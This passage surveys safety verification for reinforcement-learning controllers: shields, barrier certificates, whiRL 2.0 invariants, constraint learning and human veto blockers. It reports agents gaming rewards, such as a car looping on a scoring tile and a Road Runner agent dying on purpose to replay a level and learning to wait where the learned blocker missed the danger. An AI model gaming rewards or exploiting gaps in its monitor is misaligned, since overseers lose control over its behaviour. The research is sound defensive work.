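Like any shield, this one is only as reliable as its model. Zhu and colleagues replace non-polynomial terms with Taylor approximations and treat each time step as a straight-line movement. These approximations are good near the upright position but worse far from it. For example, the cubic approximation to sin η is within 0.1% of the true value at 30° but about 7.5% too low at 90°. The 30° limits therefore keep the pendulum steadier and also make the analysis more reliable.

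Larger changes require a new shield. Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, and a network trained on the original pendulum failed 77 times. They synthesized a shield for the heavier pendulum in 581 seconds, and it prevented all the failures. Training a network of the same size took at least 1,500 seconds. Because they gave the synthesizer the new mass, the experiment shows that repair is quick once someone has measured the change, but not how well the old shield would have protected the heavier pendulum.

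The method can also allow for a disturbance d, such as wind or the curve of a road, if it has known bounds. In the one-variable system, suppose each step becomes x′ = 1.1x + 0.1a + 0.1d. Under the program, a disturbance of up to about 2.8 in either direction cannot push the state out of the invariant, since 0.8 × 1.414 + 0.1 × 2.8 is about 1.41. The third condition still fails, because at x = 0 any disturbance raises E. For systems like this, the verifier has to use the weaker requirement that E(s′) ≤ 0 whenever E(s) ≤ 0, which is enough for an inductive invariant.

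The runtime check also needs a margin. If the predicted next state is 1.40, the monitor lets the network act, but a disturbance of 1 moves the system to 1.50. To be sound, the monitor has to test the next state under the worst disturbance rather than a single predicted state.

The disturbance bounds are another weak point. Zhu and colleagues assume that fitting a normal distribution to observed disturbances can provide tight bounds, but a normal distribution has no largest value. If the bounds are set at three standard deviations, independent disturbances exceed them in about 0.27% of steps, or 13 or 14 times in a 5,000-step run. The proof is exact but assumes the bounds hold, so the guarantee is statistical.

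The user also has to choose the degree of the polynomial. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but it found one of degree 4 in 22.6 seconds and one of degree 8 in 23.6 seconds. The degree 8 shield was less restrictive, intervening 30,787 times compared with 40,542 for degree 4. Both counts are far above the 65 in the main experiment, so the setup presumably differed. For the self-driving car, degree 8 increased the overhead from about 7% to 27%, because the monitor evaluates a longer polynomial at every step.

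With more variables, high degrees soon become impractical. A polynomial in the 16 variables of the eight-car platoon can have up to 153 terms at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8. The solver succeeded at degrees 2 and 4 but ran out of time at degree 8.

Finally, a person has to specify the unsafe states, because the equations don't determine which limits are right. The same kind of network that needed no correction under the 90° limits broke the 30° limits 41 times.

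### Certificates for the network itself

Neural networks can replace polynomials as certificates. They can represent a much wider range of functions, and the user does not have to choose a degree. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the general procedure, which trains a network to meet the barrier conditions on sampled states and then uses formal verification to check them everywhere. Verification is essential because a certificate that holds at every sampled state may still fail between samples.

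*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state is two positions and two velocities, and the controller sets two thrusters. The craft must never exceed a speed limit that falls as it approaches, from about 0.22 m/s at a distance of 10 m to 0.2 m/s at the target.

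Almost every network design trained with ordinary reinforcement learning docked reliably in 4,000 random trials per network, but safety varied erratically with network size. Networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons were safe in every trial, while those with two layers of 32 were safe in only 5%.

Unlike the simple programs of Zhu and colleagues, the controller that Mandal and colleagues verify is the neural network itself. Their certificate is a second network, V, that has to meet three conditions for some constants α > β and ε > 0:

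- V ≤ β in every starting state.
- V ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the docking area with V ≤ β, one step of the controller lowers V by at least ε.

The conditions keep the craft out of the unsafe states, as a barrier certificate does. They also prove a liveness property, that the craft must eventually dock, because V has to keep falling until then and has a lowest possible value. The bound on docking time can be very loose. In the experiments, β was 1 and ε was 10⁻⁷, so if V never drops below −10, the proof allows up to 110 million steps. In simulation, most of the networks docked the craft in 50 to 60 steps.

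The search is another counterexample-guided loop. It trains the controller and the certificate together until they meet the conditions on all sampled states. The verifier Marabou then either proves the conditions for every state or returns a state that violates them. If it returns a violation, the loop adds points near that state to the training data and continues.

The plain version of this loop succeeded in one of five attempts, each limited to 12 hours, for starting positions within 1 m of the target along each axis. It never succeeded for larger areas. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of V by hand in the docking area and in the unsafe region, so training had to shape V only for the states in between. This extended the range to 3 m, where two of five attempts succeeded.

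To cover more distant starting positions, they built the proof in stages. A first controller and certificate cover a small area around the target. A second pair covers a larger area and only has to bring the craft into the region where the first certificate applies. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 m along each axis and took 5.7 hours in total. This is still a small part of the task, since the original benchmark starts 150 m away. The controllers are also small, each with only two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

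Mandal and colleagues also tried k-induction, which involves assuming that a property holds for k consecutive steps and trying to prove that it holds at the next. They wanted to prove that the craft always docks, using properties such as decreasing distance to the target. But when the craft is close to the target along one axis, it often has to make elaborate manoeuvres, and these kept producing counterexamples. In another attempt, they divided the space into cells and looked for loops among the possible moves between them. Even with small cells, they found loops that the real craft would not follow.

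These failures concern liveness, so they are not evidence against k-induction for safety rules. K-induction may still work for liveness, too. A companion paper from the same group, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), presents k-induction as a scalable way to prove that the craft docks. This approach measures distance as the sum of the distances along the two axes and allows that sum to increase temporarily.

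If the model of the spacecraft is correct, the verified controller needs no monitor. But any further training requires a new proof, so the switching method of Zhu and colleagues is better suited to an agent that keeps learning.

### Larger systems and stricter proofs

Work since 2024 has made certificates easier to propose and has extended them to much larger systems, though with restrictions. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts with the value function that many agents already have, which estimates the long-term return from each state. Adding a learned correction to this function gives a candidate certificate that the system will settle at its target. The certificate's value only has to fall over several steps rather than at every step, which makes the certificate easier to learn. However, it concerns stability rather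 than safety, and the paper notes that formally verifying such certificates together with neural policies is still computationally difficult.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) handle the largest systems, in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. They consider monotone systems, in which a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. Road traffic is an example, since extra cars on a stretch of road never reduce the number of cars further on. They also require that "unsafe" means too much of something, such as too many cars.

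With these restrictions, verification takes far less computation. Suppose that the certificate V also rises with the state, and that the invariant consists of the states with V ≤ δ. Divide the states into boxes. If the lowest corner of a box has V > δ, the whole box lies outside the invariant and needs no check. Otherwise, simulate one step from the highest corner. If V ≤ δ after that step, the same holds for all of the infinitely many states in the box, because none of them leads to a higher state.

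With this method, Alavi and colleagues certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in about 13 minutes, using 13,666 samples. They also trained a neural controller together with its certificate for 9,000 oscillators in under 7 minutes. Two earlier methods, which do not exploit monotonicity, failed to finish on a predator–prey model with only three variables.

The comparison shows that the extra structure helps, but not that certificates now scale to thousands of variables in general. The method as it stands doesn't cover the pendulum, which can fall in either direction and so has unsafe states at both high and low angles. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their experiments use systems that are already monotone. The user also has to know that the system is monotone, because the method assumes it.

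*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that a "verified" certificate may not satisfy the original conditions. To make verification feasible, many tools ignore a small area around the target, approximate difficult functions, or tolerate small numerical errors. Cao and colleagues ran five existing methods on 51 systems, each supported by at least one of the methods. The methods certified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed when the researchers rechecked them without any of these relaxations. Four of the failures were polynomial certificates checked with sums of squares, the technique that Zhu and colleagues use for their invariants.

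In LLM2Cert, a language model proposes a controller and a certificate as explicit formulas. Automatic solvers then try to prove each condition, and any condition they cannot settle goes to Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. A second language-model agent writes the Lean proofs and repairs them when Lean rejects them. Failed candidates go back to the first model with the counterexamples or error messages.

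One example is a system with two variables that starts within 0.6 of the origin. The unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a certificate that, with the sign convention used above, is E = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so the invariant is the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth, that E decreases everywhere on the edge of the invariant, involved a cosine, and the only applicable solver could not handle it within 30 seconds. The agent proved this condition in Lean on the third attempt, showing that E falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the edge.

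LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems under the strict conditions. The model's first proposals, before any feedback, succeeded on 63. On the 51 systems above, LLM2Cert verified 40, while the older methods combined had certificates that passed the strict recheck on 11. Cao and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and limited every method to 40 minutes per system, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other problems. The strict recheck is stronger evidence because it tests the older methods' own certificates.

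The controllers in LLM2Cert are formulas rather than networks trained by reinforcement learning. A formula with a proved invariant could still serve as the backup for a learned policy, because the switching method needs a controller and an invariant proved for it. But the proof in the example assumes that the controller acts continuously, so the monitor would also have to look one cycle ahead, as it does for the car approaching the wall.

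## Searching a trained network for invariants: whiRL 2.0

Zhu and colleagues verified a simple program because their network was too hard to verify. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) worked directly on smaller networks in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, searches for limits that a trained network's outputs never cross. A person specifies the output property and the relevant inputs, and the tool finds the numerical limits.

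The main test case was Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If senders together exceed a connection's capacity, packets queue up or get lost. After each decision, Aurora receives three measurements. The latency gradient shows whether delays are growing, the latency ratio compares current delays with the shortest so far, and the sending ratio compares the sending rate with the arrival rate. Ideally, both ratios equal 1. Aurora's inputs are the last ten sets of measurements, or 30 numbers. It has one hidden layer of 48 neurons and one output. A positive output raises the rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

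whiRL 2.0 passes its questions to Marabou, the verifier that Mandal and colleagues later used for their spacecraft. Each question asks whether any input that meets a given condition can produce an unwanted output.

### Proofs that cover whole runs

Each such question covers only one decision. To cover a whole run, whiRL 2.0 alternates between two techniques. The first, bounded model checking, chains k copies of the network together and looks for a violation within k steps of a starting state. It cannot rule out a violation after step k.

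K-induction searches for a sequence of k acceptable states followed by a violation, starting from any state, even one the system never reaches. If no such sequence exists and the first k states of every run are acceptable, then no run contains a violation, because the first violation would have to end such a sequence. If a sequence exists but starts in an unreachable state, the result is inconclusive, and the tool tries a larger k.

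The car braking towards the wall shows why a larger k helps. Suppose the car always brakes, never exceeds 5 m/s, and moves in steps of 0.1 s. With k = 1, the proof of x ≤ 10 fails on states such as 9.9 m at 1.2 m/s. Braking removes 0.2 m/s at each step. If 26 safe states came before a violation, the car would still be moving in the last of them, so its speed in the first would have been above 5 m/s. No such sequence exists, so k = 26 proves the rule for any car whose first 26 states are safe. This proof doesn't need the stopping distance, which a person had to work out for the earlier invariant.

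For a liveness property, k-induction looks for k consecutive states in which the good event fails to happen. Amir and colleagues used this to prove two properties of Aurora that the first version of their tool, which had only bounded model checking, could not settle:

- If conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate. The proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds.
- If conditions stay poor, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The proof used k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer.

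Both proofs show that the rate changes within a fixed number of decisions, not just eventually. While conditions stay excellent, at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate, and while they stay poor, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers it. These deadlines make it possible for a monitor to check both properties.

The difference in running time reflects the number of copies. Each hidden neuron is either active or inactive, so two copies of Aurora have up to 2^96 (about 10^29) combinations, and five copies have up to 2^240 (about 10^72). The verifier avoids checking most of them. The overlap between inputs also helps. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements, so the five inputs contain only 42 separate numbers rather than 150.

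The formula for "poor" covers only cases where the sending ratio is at least 2 and delays stay close to their minimum. This describes a network with small buffers, which drops packets instead of queueing them. The proof does not cover congestion that causes long delays.

### The search for a bound

Aurora should also never lower its rate in excellent conditions. This is a safety property, and earlier work with the first version of the tool had shown that Aurora violates it. Amir and colleagues therefore searched for a limit on how large a decrease Aurora could output. They defined excellent conditions as those in which all ten sets of measurements have a latency gradient within ε of zero, a latency ratio between 1 and 1 + ε, and a sending ratio of exactly 1.

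The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the lowest output Aurora can produce in these conditions is −0.35. The tool searches for this value with a precision of 0.1, starting with the range from −1 to 0, and each query halves the range.

| Can the output be this low or lower? | Marabou's answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | No | −0.5 to 0 |
| −0.25 | Yes | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| −0.375 | No | −0.375 to −0.25 |
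| −0.3125 | Yes | −0.375 to −0.3125 |

The remaining range is now narrower than 0.1, so the search returns −0.375. Marabou has proved that no output in excellent conditions is that low. Halving the range works because if no output is as low as one value, none can be as low as any smaller value. A precision of 0.001 would take ten queries.

Amir and colleagues call this bound invariant A. The real search took a few seconds, but the paper does not report the value it found, so readers cannot judge how serious the fault is. The published procedure also relies on the lowest value in the starting range being impossible, but never checks this. If Marabou's result were "yes" every time, the search would return that value without a proof, so a user should check it separately.

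Invariant B concerns the opposite fault, Aurora failing to slow down when it is losing packets. Here the search fixes the unwanted output, a rate that does not fall, and varies the inputs. The user chooses a maximum sending ratio P, and the tool looks for a value L such that Aurora always slows down if all ten sending ratios lie between L and P and delays stay low. With P = 9, for example, the tool might prove this for the range 5 to 9, find a counterexample in 3 to 9, and then prove it for 4 to 9. It would return L = 4, because the search stops once it has located L to within 1.

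### Invariants a policy has and invariants it should have

Invariant A has been proven for Aurora, but it only bounds the size of a fault. An enforcer that blocked every output at or below the bound would never intervene on this network in excellent conditions, because the proof rules out such outputs. It would allow every smaller decrease, although the original rule forbids them all.

Someone who knows what a congestion controller is for has to supply the original rule, but a program can enforce it without a search. The program replaces a negative output with zero whenever all 30 inputs lie in the excellent range. A designer could use invariant A to learn how large that correction might be.

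DeepRM, a network that assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs, is a clearer example. It should schedule a job when all resources are free and wait when none are. The first version of whiRL proved the first property for a queue of small jobs, but found counterexamples to the second for both small and large jobs. With whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that, if the queue contains five identical jobs, DeepRM always prefers scheduling job 2 to waiting, however busy the system is. DeepRM therefore never waits with such a queue, and it passed the first test only because it is biased towards job 2. A monitor built from this invariant would enforce that bias even when DeepRM should wait.

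Amir and colleagues list invariant inference among the techniques they applied to DeepRM, but the proof they describe relies on abstraction. They let the resource-use inputs take any value between 0 and 1, so the result holds for every level of use. They do not describe a binary search for this case.

### One decision at a time

Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a division of all states into two sets with no transition between them. The invariant is inductive if the division separates the starting states from the bad ones. Finding a useful division is undecidable in general. Invariants A and B do not provide one, because each limits what the network does in a single decision, and neither search considers which states can follow which.

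A controller can perform poorly over a whole run even if each decision is bounded. Suppose invariant A limits each decrease to 20% of the current rate. The liveness proof guarantees that at least one of any two decisions in excellent conditions is an increase, but it sets no minimum size for that increase. A controller that alternately cut its rate by 20% and raised it by 1% would satisfy both results, yet after ten decisions it would be sending at about 34% of its original rate. Conditions could stay excellent throughout, since a slower sender does not cause congestion.

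### Equal rewards, different invariants

Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same average reward as the original. The search for invariant B found that some copies failed to slow down only when the highest of the ten sending ratios was at least twice the lowest. In other copies, the failures depended on the absolute size of the ratios rather than how much they varied, so a copy might behave correctly up to some ratio M and fail just above it.

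Average reward therefore did not predict how a copy would behave on unfamiliar inputs. An invariant found in one network may not hold in another, even if the two have the same training data and earn similar rewards, so a developer would have to repeat the search after each round of training. This is feasible if the search takes seconds. The result is weaker evidence of how common such differences are, because the paper does not report how many copies showed each pattern.

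### From bounds to training and monitoring

Later tools train a network using the gap between the bound it satisfies and the bound it should satisfy. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes a verifier called Reinfier. The user writes a rule with some of its numbers left blank, and Reinfier searches for "breakpoints", the values at which the rule changes from proven to false. If the output should stay above 0, Reinfier might first prove only that it stays above −5, and after more training that it stays above −2.

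Reinfier uses each counterexample to shorten its search. In the invented example above, the counterexample found at −0.25 might produce −0.33, and the search could then move directly to −0.33. When a rule has several blanks, however, Reinfier uses binary search for only one and steps through the values of the others. If a second blank has 100 possible values, Reinfier needs about 100 binary searches.

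A companion program, Reintrainer, adjusts the rewards according to the remaining gap and repeats training and verification until Reinfier proves that the network satisfies every rule. A person still has to write the rules. In tests on six standard control tasks, Reintrainer earned higher rewards and satisfied the rules better than an earlier method that also alternates training with verification.

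*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to a larger congestion controller, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. One of its rules, similar to the one Aurora violates, is that the controller must not reduce the amount of data it allows in transit if queueing delays have been low. The verifier computes limits on the network's output for a whole range of delays at once. Training then rewards the controller for keeping these limits within what the rule allows.

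In tests, the verifier fully certified this rule at 62% to 71% of steps, at least 1.8 times the share for the original controller. Each certificate covers a range of delays but uses the observed values of the other inputs, so it applies only to the situation at that step. The calculation overestimates the range of outputs, so a missing certificate does not prove a violation. The researchers computed certificates while the controller ran but used them to score it, not to block its decisions.

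Amir and colleagues did not build a monitor from either of their bounds, and no published monitor seems to use such bounds as its rule. The closest work is *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses verification to determine when a shield needs to run. The method divides the possible inputs into regions and uses sampling to label each one safe or unsafe. A verifier then checks the regions labelled safe and relabels any in which it finds a counterexample. The shield runs only in regions that were not verified as safe. This reduces the work of shielding, but someone still has to define an unsafe action. The labels also apply only to the network that was verified, so further training makes them unreliable.

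### Larger networks and longer runs

Proofs about runs have scaled more slowly than proofs about single decisions. The k-induction work in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* began with a docking controller that had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Verification was slow, and in many regions it found counterexamples for every k tested. In one counterexample, the spacecraft flew away from its target for many steps before turning round. The researchers reduced each layer to 20 neurons and changed the reward to favour direct routes.

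They then divided the states into 71 regions and proved for each that, within k steps, either the distance to the target or the speed decreases, with k between 1 and 12. Half of the proofs took less than two seconds, but the slowest took about 72 minutes. These proofs imply that the craft eventually starts moving towards the target, but not that it arrives. The researchers left the second half of the docking proof to future work.

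Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find the same imbalance across the field. Tools for verifying single decisions are the most mature. Verification over many steps still has no standard benchmarks, and its main obstacle is scalability.

The survey also covers methods that map all the inputs leading to an unsafe action, whereas invariant B locates one edge of one range. On a small collision-avoidance task, an exact map took 6,352 seconds. Approximate methods took 0.3 to 13 seconds and found about 90% of the unsafe inputs, but they found only about 76% on a simulated lunar lander. A monitor that relied only on an approximate map would miss the rest, so the verification step in *Verification-Guided Shielding* is essential.

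Networks with memory are harder to verify because their decisions depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Marzari and colleagues note that transformers raise a further difficulty. Many verifiers are designed for piecewise-linear networks such as Aurora, and a transformer's attention mechanism is not piecewise linear.

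## Learning constraints from human demonstrations and vetoes

All the methods so far start from a rule that a person wrote, even if a program then strengthened it. But some rules are hard to write. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. A skilled driver may avoid such terrain without being able to define it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover the rule from the routes these drivers choose. A more direct approach is to train a program on the moments when a human supervisor steps in.

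### The constraint that best explains a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with an environment model and a known reward, such as a penalty for each metre walked. They assume that people usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones, so the probability of a route ξ is proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is its total reward. A constraint C forbids certain states or actions, and therefore every route that contains them. The probability of a set D of N independent demonstrations is then

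P(D | C) = [product of e^R(ξ) over the demonstrations] / Z(C)^N

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all the routes that C still allows. If any demonstration breaks C, the probability is zero. Otherwise C affects only Z(C), so the best constraint is the one that rules out the routes people would most likely have taken but never did.

Without further limits, the best answer is always to forbid everything that no demonstrator did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding small constraints one at a time:

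1. Start with no constraints.
2. List every state, action or feature of the environment that appears in no demonstration. For each, calculate the probability that a route would include it under the current constraints.
3. Take the item with the highest probability, and calculate how much closer the predicted routes would come to the demonstrated ones if it were forbidden.
4. If the improvement is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise forbid the item and return to step 2.

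The algorithm measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but two greedy additions rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would, and the share never falls below about 63% for larger sets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same trade-off as a single objective that subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set.

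### Ten people and two routes

Suppose that people can reach a building by a short route across a yard, with a reward of −4, or by a longer route around it, with a reward of −6. Without a constraint, the probability of the longer route is

e^−6 / (e^−4 + e^−6) ≈ 0.12

The probability that ten people all take the longer route is then about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Forbidding the yard leaves only the longer route, which raises the probability to 1, so the algorithm adds that constraint.

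The stopping rule does not account for the number of demonstrations, even though ten are much stronger evidence than one. Forbidding the yard lowers the KL divergence from 2.13 to 0 whether one person or ten took the longer route, and this drop is well above Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1. A single person who took the longer route by chance, which happens 12% of the time, would be enough to ban the yard. In their tests, false constraints were more common with fewer demonstrations.

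But if even one of the ten people cuts across the yard, the algorithm can never choose the ban, because the ban would make that demonstration impossible. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if no demonstration violates it.

The method also misses dangers that the demonstrators had no reason to approach. Suppose a third route, with a reward of −10, crosses a railway line. Once the yard is forbidden, the model gives this route a probability of only 1.8%, and banning it would lower the KL divergence by about 0.018. This is below the threshold, so the algorithm does not forbid crossing the railway, no matter how dangerous it is. The learned constraint would therefore not stop an agent from crossing the line to make a delivery on the other side.

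Scobee and Sastry saw the same effect in a simulated 9 × 9 grid. From 100 demonstrations, their algorithm correctly identified constraints on states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking between two points around an obstacle, on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but banned only some of its cells, along with three free cells. These bans made all the obstacle's cells unlikely on a walk between the same two points, but a robot that started somewhere else might still enter one of the obstacle's unbanned cells.

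### Wrong rewards and mere preferences

The inferred ban depends on the assumed reward. Suppose the yard is steep, so the short route's true reward is −8 rather than −4. Each person then takes the longer route with probability 0.88 even though nothing forbids the yard, and ten people all do so with probability 0.28. If they do, an algorithm that still assumes −4 would ban the yard.

A preference can produce the same data. Suppose the yard is flat, but people enjoy the view on the longer route and value it at 4. The longer route is then worth −2 to them and the short one −4, so the probabilities are again 0.88 and 28%, and the algorithm would mistake their preference for a safety constraint.

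One remedy is to learn the reward from behaviour too, as Scobee and Sastry did for their volunteers using recordings of people crossing the floor without the obstacle. This helps if such a baseline exists, but behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour, no method that uses only demonstrations can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, this ambiguity has two sources. One is potential shaping, which adds amounts that cancel out along a route and is harmless in the example because it changes both totals equally. The other is any change to the reward in situations the expert never reaches. A learner therefore has little basis for distinguishing a forbidden yard from one that people strongly dislike.

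Changing the penalties for each route can help distinguish a preference from a constraint. If a flood adds a penalty of 10 to the longer route, almost all the people who merely like the view will cross the yard, while people who obey a ban will still go around. Several methods infer a single constraint shared by demonstrations of different tasks, which can provide such evidence if the tasks differ enough.

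*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) allows constraints to carry different penalties, so a disliked behavior need not be banned outright. A designer building a monitor would have to decide how high a penalty must be for the behavior to count as forbidden. Most work in the field, including *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still assumes the reward is given.

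### From a grid to a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's method considers each state and action separately, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take infinitely many positions. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of banned items with a neural network. The network assigns each state and action a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "allowed". Training alternates between two steps:

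1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while mostly staying within what the network currently allows.
2. Adjust the network to give higher values to the expert's steps and lower values to the agent's steps.

When the agent behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel. An extra term in the objective pushes all values towards 1, which discourages unnecessary bans.

In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned 3 points each time it entered certain tiles. An ordinary agent collected more points by moving on and off the same tile. With the learned constraint, the agent went around the track as the expert did. In two other tests, simulated robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, but the expert never went further back than a fixed line. The more complex robot, a four-legged "ant", had a state of 113 numbers. Agents trained with the learned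 constraint matched the expert on all three tasks, as did agents trained with an adapted form of imitation learning. A simple classifier of expert and non-expert runs did much worse.

The researchers then applied the constraints learned from the ant to two new robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-shaped robot that had to move in a circle. Only the agents that used Anwar and colleagues' constraint matched the expert. The other two methods produced no violations, but their constraints evidently forbade too much, because their agents earned less reward than one that ignored the constraint. A violation count alone is therefore a poor test, since a constraint that bans almost everything will pass it.

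The learned constraint is far from an enforceable rule. The network's values never reach exactly 1, so even safe steps count as slight violations, and if no violation were allowed, no policy would be permitted. Anwar and colleagues therefore allow a small amount of violation, which helps with training but does not forbid any particular step. They also had to choose the inputs for one transfer test by hand, using only the robot's position. The actual boundary in the robot tests was a single straight line, much simpler than "terrain that would flip the vehicle".

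### Learning without unsafe runs

The agent in this procedure discovers the constraint by repeatedly breaking it, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Some later methods use a fixed set of recordings instead. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) point out that the main earlier method of this kind needs recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint. Their method uses only safe demonstrations. It first learns a model of how the system moves near the demonstrated states, then draws on two kinds of evidence.

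The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are mathematical conditions that any optimal choice under a constraint must satisfy. Suppose a driver's reward for stopping at position x is −(x − 12)², which is highest at 12 m, but the driver stops at 10 m. At 10 m, moving forward would still raise the reward at a rate of 4 per metre. For 10 m to be optimal, there must be a constraint that offsets this gain, and its boundary must be at exactly 10 m. If the driver had stopped at 12 m, the conditions would give no sign of a constraint. The conclusion also depends on the assumed reward, because if the driver's real target was 10 m, no constraint is needed to explain the stop.

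The other kind of evidence is simulated and takes the place of recordings of unsafe behaviour. The method uses the learned model to find small changes to a demonstration that would have earned more reward. Since the expert didn't make these changes, the method treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on simulated robot-control tasks, their method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from recordings, and that the resulting agents were safer. This is encouraging, particularly because all the data were safe. But the method treats any missed reward as evidence of danger, so a clumsy expert could create false constraints. To make training practical, it also replaces the exact KKT conditions with an approximate penalty for each step, so a network that scores well on this penalty may still have the wrong boundary.

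### What safe demonstrations can identify

Even perfect demonstrations cannot reveal the exact rule the expert had in mind. Qadri and colleagues distinguish the failure set, the states where failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also includes every state from which failure is inevitable. In the car-and-wall example, the failure set is x > 10, and the backward reachable tube is x + v²/(2b) > 10, which is everything outside the largest controlled invariant set.

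In the proof, a driver who never crashes never enters the tube, because entering it would make a crash unavoidable. Forbidding the tube therefore rules out nothing a safe driver would do. Conversely, a driver who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, because the failure set lies inside the tube. So the best safe policies are the same under either rule, and no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule the driver was following.

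Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of constraint learning recovers exactly the tube. In the example, it would learn the stopping-distance condition without being given any mechanics. This would be useful for a monitor, because the learned rule would already include the necessary lookahead. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has a similar step. It also bans any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and repeats this until nothing changes.

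The drawback is that the tube depends on the demonstrator's vehicle. Suppose a program learns the condition from drivers whose brakes decelerate at 2 m/s², and a designer applies it to other cars moving at 3 m/s:

| Position | Brakes of the new car | Learned condition | Where the new car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 4 m/s² | Forbids the state | 9.125 m, so the ban is unnecessary |
| 7.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | Allows the state | 10.5 m, so the car hits the wall |

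The wall's position would have applied to all three cars, but safe demonstrations do not isolate it. Anwar and colleagues' constraint transferred to other robots, which is consistent with this because the constraint was a fixed line and the robots could presumably stop close to it.

The theorem assumes exact optimisation and an expert who takes every permitted action with some probability. Real demonstrators leave many safe states unvisited, so constraint learning from a few dozen runs will fall short of the theorem's result, which is the best it can achieve.

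### Learning from vetoes

A veto labels a specific action as unacceptable, so a learner doesn't need to know the reward to interpret it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested learning from vetoes on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action the agent proposed. The researchers then trained a neural network, the "blocker", to imitate these decisions, and ran the game at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker vetoing actions in place of the person.

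| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| *Space Invaders* | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| *Road Runner* | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the blocker prevented all catastrophes and the agent still learned to play well. In *Pong*, the same blocker also stopped other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

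The researchers also trained agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but were no longer blocked after the human left. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty in *Pong* and *Road Runner* exceeded the largest return an agent could earn. In an additional test in *Pong*, an agent that continued to learn attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. The rate fell to 3 when the researchers stopped the learning, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its preferred action. This suggests that the catastrophes continued because the network gradually lost what it had learned about the danger as the agent stopped encountering it, which is a strong reason to keep the blocker on while a network continues to train.

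*Road Runner* was harder because a player can die in many ways. The agent also had an incentive to die, because losing a life at the right moment let it repeat the easy first level and collect more points. The first blocker worked well until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top-right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed to recognise the danger. The death rate rose until it was almost as high as it had been without oversight.

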